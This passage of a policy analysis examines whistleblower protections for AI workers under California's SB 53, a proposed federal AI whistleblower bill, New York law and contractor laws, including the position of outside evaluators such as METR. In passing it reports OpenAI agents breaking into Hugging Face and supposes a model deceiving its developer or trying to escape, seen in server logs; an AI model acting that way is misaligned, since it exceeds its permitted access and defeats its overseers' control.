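Some legislators may not have noticed the job test. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), listed 13 ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The list includes the removal of contractors but not the new job test, which appears only in item 33 of a long description of the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a shorter summary of the same text for the floor vote, still described the protection as one for "an employee". Members also had little time to check. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly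 passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, a week after the amendments, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day.

It is unclear who asked for the job test. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved.

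### Must the harm already have happened?

San Francisco Public Press also concluded that SB 53 mostly protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred. By its account, they may report only the four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require that somebody has already been hurt. Wiener told the paper he thought a report could come before or after the harm.

The text of the law supports Wiener. It uses the term "critical safety incident" to define who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report. Even that definition covers people responsible for the risk of such incidents, so it does not require an incident to have occurred. A covered employee may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet. A researcher with good grounds to believe that an unreleased model could help someone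 start an epidemic can therefore report the danger before any harm occurs.

Past harm does matter, mainly for employees without safety duties, when they want to report that the company failed to notify the state of a critical safety incident. They may report that failure because it breaks the law, but the company usually has no duty to notify the state until someone has died or been injured. LawAI notes one exception, which is that the company must also report deception by a model if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so an engineer who wanted to report OpenAI for keeping such an incident from the state would have needed reason to think that the agents had also deceived the company. False statements and violations of the company's framework are illegal even if nobody has been hurt,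 so any employee can report them early.

SB 53 requires a whistleblower to have reasonable cause to believe that a risk could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in one incident. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had backed an early draft, complained to San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Reasonable cause is much less than proof, but her complaint has some force because the employee still needs grounds to think the harm could be that large. LawAI worries that this will deter people, since the size of a new kind of disaster is very hard to estimate. It adds that a model which might kill hundreds of people separately, at different times and in different ways, may not count.

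### What a job test gains and loses

LawAI sees one advantage in the job test. People whose jobs cover critical safety incidents are probably best able to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

That is likely true, but a safety researcher's report is just as good under a law that also protects the accountant. A job test can improve the average quality of reports only by discouraging worse ones, such as a report from a salesperson who half understood a test result. LawAI writes that the Attorney General's office and the Office of Emergency Services both need access to more expertise, and an office with few experts could waste a lot of time on false alarms. However, SB 53 already denies protection to people who lack reasonable cause for their belief, and somebody who knows little about models would often fail that condition.

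The other advantage of requiring a safety job is secrecy, since fewer people have a protected right to pass on confidential information, but the gain seems small. Covered employees may report a catastrophic risk only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 exempts their reports from the state's public records law, and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government. The Legislature could have applied the same safeguards to reports from all employees. Any employee can already give the Attorney General confidential information about a violation of law, so the job requirement adds secrecy only for information about dangers that are legal.

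However, the job test makes it harder for people to know whether they are protected. Before reporting a danger, an engineer has to judge whether the employer is a frontier developer, whether the risk is large enough, and whether a court would consider the engineer responsible for it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published in Tech Policy Press, predicts that the law's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive, which favours the side with more money. The trade groups also objected to unclear wording, writing in a letter that the California Legislature reproduced in its summary that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective and asking for a bright line. The job test added another unclear standard, because a court can usually decide whether someone is an employee far more easily than whether their work makes them responsible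 for a risk.

Protecting only safety staff also excludes witnesses, including some on whom the safety staff depend. Suppose an infrastructure engineer notices strange traffic in a server log and tells a friend on the safety team, who recognises that a model is trying to escape and writes to the Attorney General. The law bars the company from punishing the friend, but if the log revealed no violation of law, neither California statute clearly stops the company from firing the engineer. Engineers who know this may not pass on what they notice, which would leave safety staff with less to report.

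A test based on responsibilities also lets an employer influence who passes it. When OpenAI spread parts of its Preparedness team's work among other teams, as the *Financial Times* reported, the engineers who took it on should have become covered employees, because coverage under SB 53 depends on what people do, not on their job titles. But the company could also take those responsibilities away from an employee. SB 53 does not specify whether she must be responsible for a risk when she learns of it or when she reports it. If the company moved her to another team after she complained to her manager, she could argue that the move was itself retaliation. If the move was routine, she might lose her protection for anything she learned beforehand.

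Job tests also seem to be unusual. San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with the federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that the federal laws all protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. New York passed its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, but relies on its general whistleblower law to protect AI workers, and that law has no job test.

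There is no evidence yet on how California's version works in practice. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees. The summary does not have to include reports from anyone else, so it may give little idea of what the rest of the workforce would have reported.

### When warning people is the job

A law for safety staff protects people whose job is to report dangers, and courts have sometimes refused to treat such reports, known as duty speech, as whistleblowing. This problem arises less often under other whistleblower laws. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor said his superiors had punished him for a memo that questioned a search warrant. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. That ruling concerns the Constitution and does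 not apply to private companies. But for some years before Congress changed the law in 2012, federal courts also excluded many reports made in the course of normal duties from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal staff. Federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing still face an extra burden of proof.

A company pays a safety tester to write reports about a model's dangerous abilities, and it has to be able to judge whether those reports are any good. If every report were a protected disclosure, a tester who did careless work could respond to any dismissal with a lawsuit. Rules that exclude duty speech, meaning reports made as part of someone's job, are meant to prevent this. But a strict rule would also exclude the people who know most about a model's dangers, and they are the only people who get SB 53's special protection.

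Section 1102.5 expressly protects reports made as part of the job, but SB 53 has no such clause for reports of catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyer could argue that the Legislature left the clause out deliberately, since it had included one elsewhere in the same code.

The stronger argument is that SB 53 does protect reports made as part of the job. It defines a covered employee as someone whose job is to assess, manage or address these risks, so excluding such reports would leave hardly anything to protect. It also lists "a person with authority over the covered employee" among those who may receive a report, and safety researchers routinely tell their bosses about dangers. A court would probably protect such a report, but researchers should not have to risk their careers on that, and the Legislature could remove the doubt by copying one sentence from section 1102.5.

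Even with that sentence, a safety tester's case would be hard to prove. Someone who has written 50 unwelcome memos about risky models must show that at least one met the standard of a specific and substantial danger and contributed to the dismissal. Once the employee has shown that a protected report contributed, SB 53 shifts the burden to the company, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons.

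None of this helps a safety researcher who reports a concern to someone the law doesn't list. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired in a dispute that reportedly involved an outside evaluator, would probably count as covered employees on any reading. But neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists private evaluators as recipients. If OpenAI dismissed them for what they told the evaluator, neither statute would clearly protect them, even if talking to evaluators was part of their job.

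## Should contractors be protected like employees?

SB 53 does not protect contractors, even those who do the same red-teaming work as covered employees. Whether other laws should protect them depends partly on what "contractor" means, because people use the word for three groups.

An independent contractor works for herself. A developer might pay her directly to spend six weeks attacking a new model, and it can punish her by cancelling the contract or never hiring her again. A vendor worker is employed by a supplier, such as a data-labelling company, that assigns her work from the developer. The developer cannot dismiss her, but it can ask the supplier to take her off the project. A vendor company is the supplier itself, which might report a danger in its own name and lose its biggest customer as a result.

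A bill that protects "employees and independent contractors" may do much less for vendor workers than for the two groups it names. Vendor workers are probably the largest group of people who work on a model, since developers buy a lot of their data labelling from suppliers.

### Google's raters

Some vendor workers have lost their jobs after speaking out, though mostly about pay and conditions. Ed Stackhouse rated answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, for a supplier called Appen. In May 2023, he wrote to Congress, warning that raters had to work so fast that Bard could become dangerous. Appen dismissed him and five other raters within weeks. They told the Washington Post they had been fired for speaking out, and they complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers who organise. Google said Appen was responsible for its own employees.

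In 2025, WIRED reported that another supplier, GlobalLogic, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Two of them complained to the same agency. Google again said the supplier was responsible as their employer.

There is no public evidence that Google asked for any of these dismissals, and suppliers lay people off for many reasons. Federal labour law may have helped Stackhouse, because it protects employees who act together over their working conditions, and his complaint was partly about deadlines. It would not have helped a self-employed rater, because it excludes independent contractors. It might not have helped Stackhouse if he had warned only that Bard gave dangerous medical advice, because that is not a complaint about working conditions.

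### When California counts a contractor as an employee

California decides who is an employee by looking at the work, whatever the contract calls the worker. Under section 2775 of its Labor Code, a person who works for pay is an employee unless the company proves three things, which lawyers call the ABC test:

- **A:** the company does not control how she does the work, either on paper or in practice;
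- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business;
- **C:** she has an established trade or business of her own, of the same kind as the work.

The California Supreme Court adopted this test for some purposes in 2018, and the Legislature extended it to the whole Labor Code starting in 2020. Section 1102.5 and SB 53's whistleblower rules are both in that code, so the test should apply to them.

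An electrician who rewires a developer's office meets all three parts of the test for being a contractor. A red-teamer probably doesn't, because testing models is a normal part of a developer's business, and the company must prove all three parts. Many testers that developers call contractors may therefore already be employees, with the right to report violations of law under section 1102.5. If their work makes them responsible for the risk of a critical safety incident, they may also be covered employees under SB 53.

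But the Legislature has made many exceptions. One covers dealings between two genuine businesses that meet a long list of conditions, such as having a written contract and leaving the contractor free to work for other clients and set its own hours. An established red-teaming consultant might meet them all. A court would then apply an older test, in which the most important of many factors is whether the company has the right to control how the work is done.

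Another exception covers people who are paid to give a company feedback on its products, if the company does not control what they say, pays them at least the equivalent of the minimum wage and lets them turn down requests. A labelling company might argue that this exception covers people who rank a chatbot's answers. That argument looks weak if they have to follow a long scoring guide, because the guide largely determines what they say. Data labellers sued two large suppliers, Scale AI in 2024 and Surge AI in 2025, arguing that the companies had wrongly classed them as independent contractors.

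The ABC test is generous to workers, but it helps them most after a company has retaliated. A red-teamer cannot get a ruling on her status before she decides whether to report something. She has to guess whether a court would consider her an employee, and if the company disagrees, she will have to argue that point before anyone considers whether it retaliated.

### When the developer is also an employer

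A vendor worker, by contrast, is clearly an employee of the supplier, but she may need to show that the developer employs her too.

Section 1102.5 also binds a "client employer", but the Labor Code limits that term to clients that use supplied workers for part of their usual business, on the client's premises or worksite. A contract engineer who works in the developer's office every day would probably be covered, but a labeller who works at home or in the supplier's building may not be. The definition also leaves out clients that use five or fewer supplied workers at a time.

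She could also argue that the two companies are joint employers. In *Martinez v. Combs* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that, for minimum-wage claims, a company employs someone if it controls her wages, hours or working conditions, knowingly lets her work when it could prevent it, or has an ordinary employment relationship with her. In that case, strawberry pickers whose boss had not paid them also sued the merchants who bought the fruit. They lost their claim against the merchants because the merchants had no power over who picked it.

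A developer that only buys finished labels looks like those merchants, but a developer looks much more like an employer if it writes the scoring guide, sets the hourly targets, reads each labeller's scores and tells the supplier which labellers to drop. However, *Martinez* interpreted the state's wage rules, and a court might use a narrower test for a whistleblower claim.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

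The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect any "covered individual", which includes current and former employees and independent contractors, so protection would not depend on whether someone counts as an employee. A self-employed red-teamer would be protected if she reported a violation of federal law related to AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. She could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a supervisor. The bill would also stop the company from using an arbitration clause to keep her out of court, which is useful because many freelancers have little choice about signing one.

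The bill's definition of "employer" is also unusually broad in some ways. It covers any person or business engaged in commerce that pays a covered individual for work. It sets no minimum size or threshold for computing power, and the employer doesn't have to be an AI company. A supplier with ten labellers is therefore an employer, and so is a bank that hires a consultant to test its chatbot.

However, the definition depends on who pays, which makes coverage uncertain even for some people who work alone. Many freelancers set up a small company for tax reasons and bill through it, so the developer pays the company, which pays the freelancer. A sensible judge would probably look past that arrangement, but the developer's lawyers could argue that the freelancer isn't covered.

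### A labeller removed at the developer's request

The payment rule matters most for vendor workers. Suppose a labeller in Texas works for a vendor that ranks answers for a large developer. She notices that the scoring guide rewards answers that give working instructions for making a nerve agent. She tells her manager at the vendor, nothing changes, and she writes to the US Attorney General. The developer finds out and asks the vendor to take her off the project. The vendor has no other work for her and lets her go.

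She has a good claim against the supplier. It pays her, so it is her employer, and the bill forbids it from dismissing her because of the report. The supplier could argue that it dismissed her only to keep a customer happy, but that defense should fail if it knew why the customer was unhappy. The bill borrows a federal procedure that divides the burden of proof as SB 53 does, so she only has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal.

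A careful developer would give no reason, though. If it tells the supplier only that it wants someone else on the project, the supplier can truthfully say that it knew nothing about a report to the Attorney General. Only the developer then had a bad motive, and it was not the company that paid the worker.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) read the bill as giving researchers at outside testing organisations no claim against the developer. The same reasoning applies to a labeller, who also has a contract with her own employer and none with the developer.

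The bill could also be read more favourably to labellers, as barring a developer from punishing those whom another company employs. It says that no employer may "directly or indirectly" punish "a covered individual", without requiring that the individual be on that employer's payroll. The developer is certainly an employer, since it pays thousands of other people. Elsewhere the bill refers to "the employer of the covered individual", so its drafters could have specified the worker's own employer here too. Still, a court could easily decide that the ban was meant only for the company that pays the worker, and a labeller would be unwise to rely on the wider reading.

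The Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), which Gitau and colleagues cite in favour of wider coverage, only partly helps the labeller. The Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars retaliation against people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, also protects the employees of those companies' private contractors. But the two whistleblowers in *Lawson* were suing their own employers, private firms that managed mutual funds. The decision would support the labeller's claim against the supplier, which the bill already allows, but it did not decide whether a worker can sue her employer's customer.

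The labeller can also safely report to fewer people. The bill protects internal reports to someone at "the employer of the covered individual", which on an ordinary reading means the supplier. If she had taken her concern directly to the developer's safety team, the people most able to fix the scoring guide, the bill might not have protected her.

Gitau and colleagues propose counting as an employer any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it pays her. That would clearly cover the developer in this example. It might also cover companies that had nothing to do with her removal, but the bill punishes only those who retaliate.

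### The bill and the defence amendment

The House version defines an employer in the same words as the Senate version, so it has the same weakness. Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no votes on the House version since it went to the Committee on Education and Workforce in May 2025. Bill Sponsor showed none on the Senate version as of May 2026.

Two of the bill's sponsors, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, then tried a faster route by filing Senate Amendment 6115 to the Senate's annual defence bill, S. 4784, on 24 June 2026. The defence bill is attractive to sponsors of stalled bills because Congress passes one every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment among more than 500 that senators filed around the same time, and filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote.

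The Senate did not take up S. 4784 that summer, and BillTrack50 records that senators withdrew the motion to consider it on 23 July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that the two chambers have negotiated a compromise. None of its nine divisions is devoted to AI, but whistleblower protections could be in the main defence division or in "Other Matters". It is not yet clear whether the negotiators kept the amendment.

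Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment improves on the original bill by protecting contractors as well as employees, but this is probably a slip. The bill has included independent contractors since Grassley introduced it, as Luskin noted in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. A month before the commentary, Gitau and colleagues, a group that includes Sayidali and both co-authors, had listed contractors among the people the bill covers.

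The amendment seems unlikely to go further than the bill and protect suppliers' employees against the developer, since Sayidali and colleagues call the two sets of protections "nearly identical" and criticize the pending bills for covering only people whom a company pays. They make the same criticism of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft with its own whistleblower section.

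### New York's general whistleblower law

New York already protects independent contractors in every industry. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has defined employees to include "natural persons employed as independent contractors" who work to further the employer's business and are not themselves employers. The law protects them when they report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if reporting is part of their job. A worker who wins a case can get reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, plus punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

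Once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, people at the developers it regulates will rely on this section. A freelance tester in New York who discovers that a developer has broken the act can report it on the same terms as a salaried colleague. She can also report a serious danger that breaks no law, without having to show that it could kill more than 50 people. She generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before she goes to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

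Section 740's definition of an employee has some odd results. It covers a tester who works alone, but she may lose her protection if she hires an assistant, because she then becomes an employer. The definition also excludes vendor companies, because they are not natural persons.

New York law protects vendor workers less than the federal bill would in one respect. Section 740 protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". If a labeller reports the developer's scoring guide, the supplier that employs her could argue that the section does not protect the report because it concerns a customer's practice. The federal bill has no such restriction, so it would protect her against the supplier even if only the developer had done something wrong.

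New York's experience is still useful evidence for legislators who worry about covering independent contractors. The state has covered them for nearly five years, in an economy that includes banks, hospitals and media companies, all of which use many freelancers. Nobody seems to have shown that this led to a large number of bad claims, but the question doesn't seem to have been studied closely.

### Developers with government contracts

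Many people at AI companies may already have some federal protection because their employers sell to the government. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. Section 4701 of title 10 does the same for Defense Department and NASA contractors. Both also cover people who work for the government under personal services contracts.

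Most of what these employees may report concerns public money, such as gross waste or a violation of law related to a federal contract. But both laws also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and neither explicitly requires the danger to relate to the contract. An employee can report to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement, the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager at the company responsible for handling misconduct. If the company retaliates, she complains to the agency's inspector general, and she can sue if the agency denies her relief or takes longer than 210 days.

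In 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On a literal reading, section 4701 covers any employee of a company with a defence contract, including an engineer who works only on a consumer chatbot. On that reading, it gives her much more protection than section 1102.5 does. If she told a senator that the company was about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, she would have a respectable argument that the company could not fire her for it.

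But relying on this argument would be risky. OpenAI's award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement that federal law generally treats separately from ordinary procurement contracts, and a court might hold that section 4701 does not cover it. A court might also require some connection between the danger and the government's business. And her protection could end when the contract does, which would be an arbitrary reason for giving a safety warning to become riskier for her.

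These laws protect vendors' workers less. A labelling company is a federal subcontractor only if it helps perform the federal contract. A company that ranks answers for a general-purpose model probably isn't a subcontractor, even if the developer later sells the model to the Army along with other customers.

The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, S. 4631, would strengthen both laws. A Senate committee approved a bill with the same purpose in December 2025, and the Senate passed S. 4631 without objection on 21 May 2026, but it still needed House approval. The bill would protect contractors and subcontractors themselves as well as their employees, including workers who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract. It would also remove an exception for intelligence agencies and stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, which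 a federal appeals court allowed in 2020.

S. 4631 also covers cases where the government, as a customer, asks a contractor to get rid of someone. Current laws forbid a contractor to retaliate at an official's request, unless the official has the authority to make the request and leaves the contractor no choice. S. 4631 would remove that exception by declaring that no official has the authority to request a reprisal. An investigation could also lead to a proposal to discipline the official.

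This is close to what the labeller in Texas needs. Under the federal model, a supplier cannot excuse retaliation by saying that its customer asked for it, and the official who made the request may face discipline too. Congress could apply the same rule to an AI developer that asks a supplier to remove a whistleblower. The developer would need to face a lawsuit or a fine, though, because the government can discipline its own officials but not a private company's staff.

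### Objections to covering contractors

Contractors are often hired for only a few weeks, so a developer might reasonably worry that every tester it doesn't rehire could claim retaliation. But employees on fixed terms can already make that claim, and they have to show that a report contributed to the decision not to rehire them. A developer that had planned from the start to stop after six weeks should have little trouble proving it.

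Short contracts may be a bigger problem for the whistleblower. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers reinstatement and double back pay. Suppose a developer cancels a red-teamer's six-week, $10,000 contract halfway through. Double her lost pay is $10,000, a trivial sum for the developer, and reinstatement gets her only three more weeks of work. Her larger loss is the chance of future contracts, perhaps with several developers if others hear what happened. The bill forbids blacklisting and allows compensatory damages, but she would find it hard to prove that she lost future contracts and even harder to show how much they were worth.

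Contractors often lack context. A labeller who sees a model explain how to culture a pathogen may not know that she is looking at a safety exercise, or that the developer fixed the problem last week. Labellers are therefore likely to make more mistaken reports than the developer's own safety staff. But the law already protects only reasonable beliefs, and a regulator or manager who receives a mistaken report can check it against what the developer knows. Lack of context can also make it harder for a contractor to qualify for protection under the bill, because she may have to show a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger, and an outsider will seldom know how it responded. Gitau and colleagues want to remove that requirement for everyone, which would probably help contractors most.

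A developer may use a labelling company that recruits through a platform that pays workers through yet another firm. Making each of these companies run a reporting channel and train its managers could be expensive, which is a reason not to give them all the same administrative duties. Forbidding them all to retaliate costs very little, since a small supplier can comply by leaving whistleblowers alone. Developers might respond to the risk of being sued by keeping suppliers' staff at a greater distance, for example by telling them less about the model, and those workers would then notice fewer dangers.

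American law may not protect contract workers abroad, such as data labellers, at all. Much data labelling is done in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, and American courts presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower provision did not protect an Argentine who worked for an American company's foreign subsidiaries. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't mention work abroad. Foreign law may sometimes help these workers. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators who had worked for a local supplier to sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya.

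Some people object that a contract between two businesses should last only as long as both want it to. Companies hire contractors largely for that flexibility, and contractors can ask for better terms. But a protected right to report mainly benefits the public, which takes no part in negotiating the contract. A tester who insisted on a clause allowing her to report the client to Congress would probably lose the job to one who didn't.

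Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and publicly criticised its commissioners, who then ended his contract. The county argued that the First Amendment protected only its employees from such retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that protection did not depend on whether the law classed him as an employee or a contractor, and that judges must weigh a contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interests as a customer. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, but the case is a good precedent for legislators who want to give contractors similar protection without treating them as employees in every way.

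On the same day, in *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the Court applied the principle to a towing company that a city had stopped using after the company's owner refused to support the mayor's campaign. So a business can suffer retaliation too, but protecting a large supplier is harder to justify than protecting a freelancer. A labelling company with 5,000 staff has lawyers, other customers and a strong commercial motive to present a lost contract as punishment for whistleblowing. A court would have to decide whether the developer ended the contract because of a report, the price or the quality of the labels.

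The AI Whistleblower Protection Act probably excludes vendor companies, because courts normally read "individual" to mean a human being. Gitau and colleagues would change the word to "person", which in federal law includes organisations. There is a good case for giving vendors at least limited protection, because without it a developer can get around the rights of the vendor's workers. If the vendor refuses to dismiss the labeller who wrote to the Attorney General, the developer can switch to another vendor, and she and all her colleagues may lose their jobs.

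## Should outside auditors and evaluators be protected from the developers they test?

A labelling company that stands by a whistleblower may lose a customer. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments. But it can lose access to developers' models, and without access it could do only a small part of its work. Whistleblower laws deal mostly with jobs and wages, and seldom treat loss of access as retaliation.

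### How outside testing works

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to assess the safety of frontier models. The non-profits include METR and Apollo Research, and the main government bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most evaluators have no more access than ordinary users. A few get access to a model before its release, a version without the usual safeguards, or the model's written reasoning, typically for a few weeks at most.

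According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline payment. METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a lot of free model use. Even an unpaid evaluator therefore receives something valuable that a developer can take away.

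Evaluators who see unreleased models have to sign confidentiality agreements. The sample clauses that OpenAI published require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything. The outputs of an unreleased model, anything the evaluator discovers by using it, and the terms of the agreement are all confidential. The evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, but the sample clauses contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator, although the full contracts may have one.

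METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. None of them could veto the report, but each could redact its own information or drop out without an announcement. METR admitted sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and explained that its work depends on good relations with them.

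In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on stricter terms. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the write-up, and the company could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR understood informally that the review was only meant to protect secrets, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. Even so, it warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust oversight.

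Anthropic went furthest, announcing in October that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact, and used it on most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but considered it plausible that they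 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Those six people work alongside Anthropic's own risk staff and see much of the same material. If one of the Anthropic employees concludes that a model poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 forbids Anthropic to punish her for telling California's Attorney General. A METR employee who reaches the same conclusion has no such protection from Anthropic, because she doesn't work for it.

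### A researcher with two missing results

Suppose a researcher at another non-profit tests an unreleased model under an unpaid agreement. Her team runs eight tests. The model does nothing alarming in six of them, but in the other two it gives expert help with making a virus more contagious. The developer then releases the model, publishes only the six good results and writes that outside testing raised no serious concerns. Her directors complain privately to the developer, which replies that the two tests were badly designed. The directors would like to test the next model, so they do not pursue the complaint. She sends all eight results to the US Attorney General.

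Gitau and colleagues list selective reporting of results among the things outside researchers are well placed to notice. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not easily cover reports of it, though. A misleading safety claim may violate California's SB 53, but the federal bill protects only reports of federal violations and of dangers to which the company failed to respond appropriately. A researcher who reported such a claim could argue that the developer had deceived consumers, which federal law forbids, or that it had ignored a serious danger. This analysis assumes that a court would accept one of those arguments.

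The bill would then protect her from the non-profit, which is her employer because it pays her. This protection is worth having because a small organisation that has just lost its access to a major developer might want to get rid of the person responsible.

The bill would probably not protect her from the developer, because it defines an employer by who pays the worker. The developer could refuse to let the non-profit test its next model, or allow the tests only if she stays off the project. She would probably still be unprotected if the developer had paid for the tests, because the money would have gone to the non-profit. But she would have a claim if she had done the same tests as a freelancer and the developer had paid her directly. Without that direct payment, she could argue, as a labeller might, that the ban on "indirect" retaliation applies to any employer and not just her own, but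 the argument would be just as uncertain for her.

The developer might also sue for breach of confidentiality, though she has some protection against this. Under the bill, a contract cannot waive a whistleblower's rights. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already shields individuals from trade secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But the act doesn't cover warnings about dangers that are legal, and it protects individuals, not the non-profit that signed the agreement. Defending even a weak lawsuit could cost a small organisation more than it can afford.

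Under the bill as introduced, the non-profit would therefore have to keep the researcher and accept whatever the developer did in response. Its directors might reasonably decide to show staff fewer results in future.

### Access instead of pay

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed a fix on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. The law would cover any "person", including an organisation, that a developer has given access under a written agreement to a non-public AI system or to safety-relevant information about one. Protection would no longer depend on whether anyone had been paid.

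The proposal's wider definition of "employer", which would let the labeller in Texas sue the developer, matters just as much here. If Congress changed only the definition of who is covered, the researcher would be covered, but the ban on retaliation might still bind only the non-profit. With both changes, the developer could not lawfully punish her or the non-profit for her report, though the non-profit's claim would be clearer if it had made the report itself. Evaluators could also go straight to a federal court. The bill as introduced sends complaints to the Labor Department first, which makes less sense for an organisation, since it is not an employee.

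However, the bill's remedies are still designed for a whistleblower who has lost a job. Double back pay is worth nothing to a non-profit that was never paid. Reinstatement would require a developer to give an organisation it no longer trusts access to its unreleased models, which a judge might hesitate to order, particularly if the developer had never promised access to the next model. The non-profit could claim compensation if donors withdrew because it had lost its access, but the amount would be hard to prove.

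A fine may work better. Gitau and colleagues want to let the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $500 million, which would deter retaliation even if the evaluator had no losses that a court could measure in money.

They also suggest that courts should presume retaliation if the company acts against a whistleblower within 90 days of a report. The rule makes sense for employees, who normally expect to keep their jobs for longer than that. Outside tests often last only a few weeks, so many evaluators will lose access within 90 days of a report even if the developer is not retaliating. Congress would need to specify that the planned expiry of an agreement does not alone trigger the presumption.

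### Customers, rivals and cloud providers

An access-based definition covers many more people than the few hundred who evaluate models professionally. Suppose a developer lets a bank use an unreleased model under a written contract to build a customer-service tool. The bank is now a covered person, and arguably so is every bank employee with a login. If the bank reports a problem to a regulator and later loses access because it has not paid its bills, it can claim retaliation. The bank would probably lose, but the developer would still have to show why it ended the contract.

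The words "safety-relevant information" widen the definition further. Technology companies often send customers confidential security reports, and a customer who receives one might qualify without ever having had access to an unreleased model. The cloud companies that host a developer's models would also qualify, even though some compete with it. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems. If they did this with unreleased models, each could become a protected whistleblower against the other. A regulator might learn a lot from a rival's report to it, but the rival has an obvious motive to exaggerate, and companies are normally free to refuse to help their competitors.

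Congress could avoid most of this by covering only people who receive access to test, audit or secure a system. A bank clerk who happened to discover a danger would then have no claim against the developer. That loss is real but probably tolerable, since she doesn't depend on the developer for her living and the bank can usually buy from someone else.

### Researchers nobody invited

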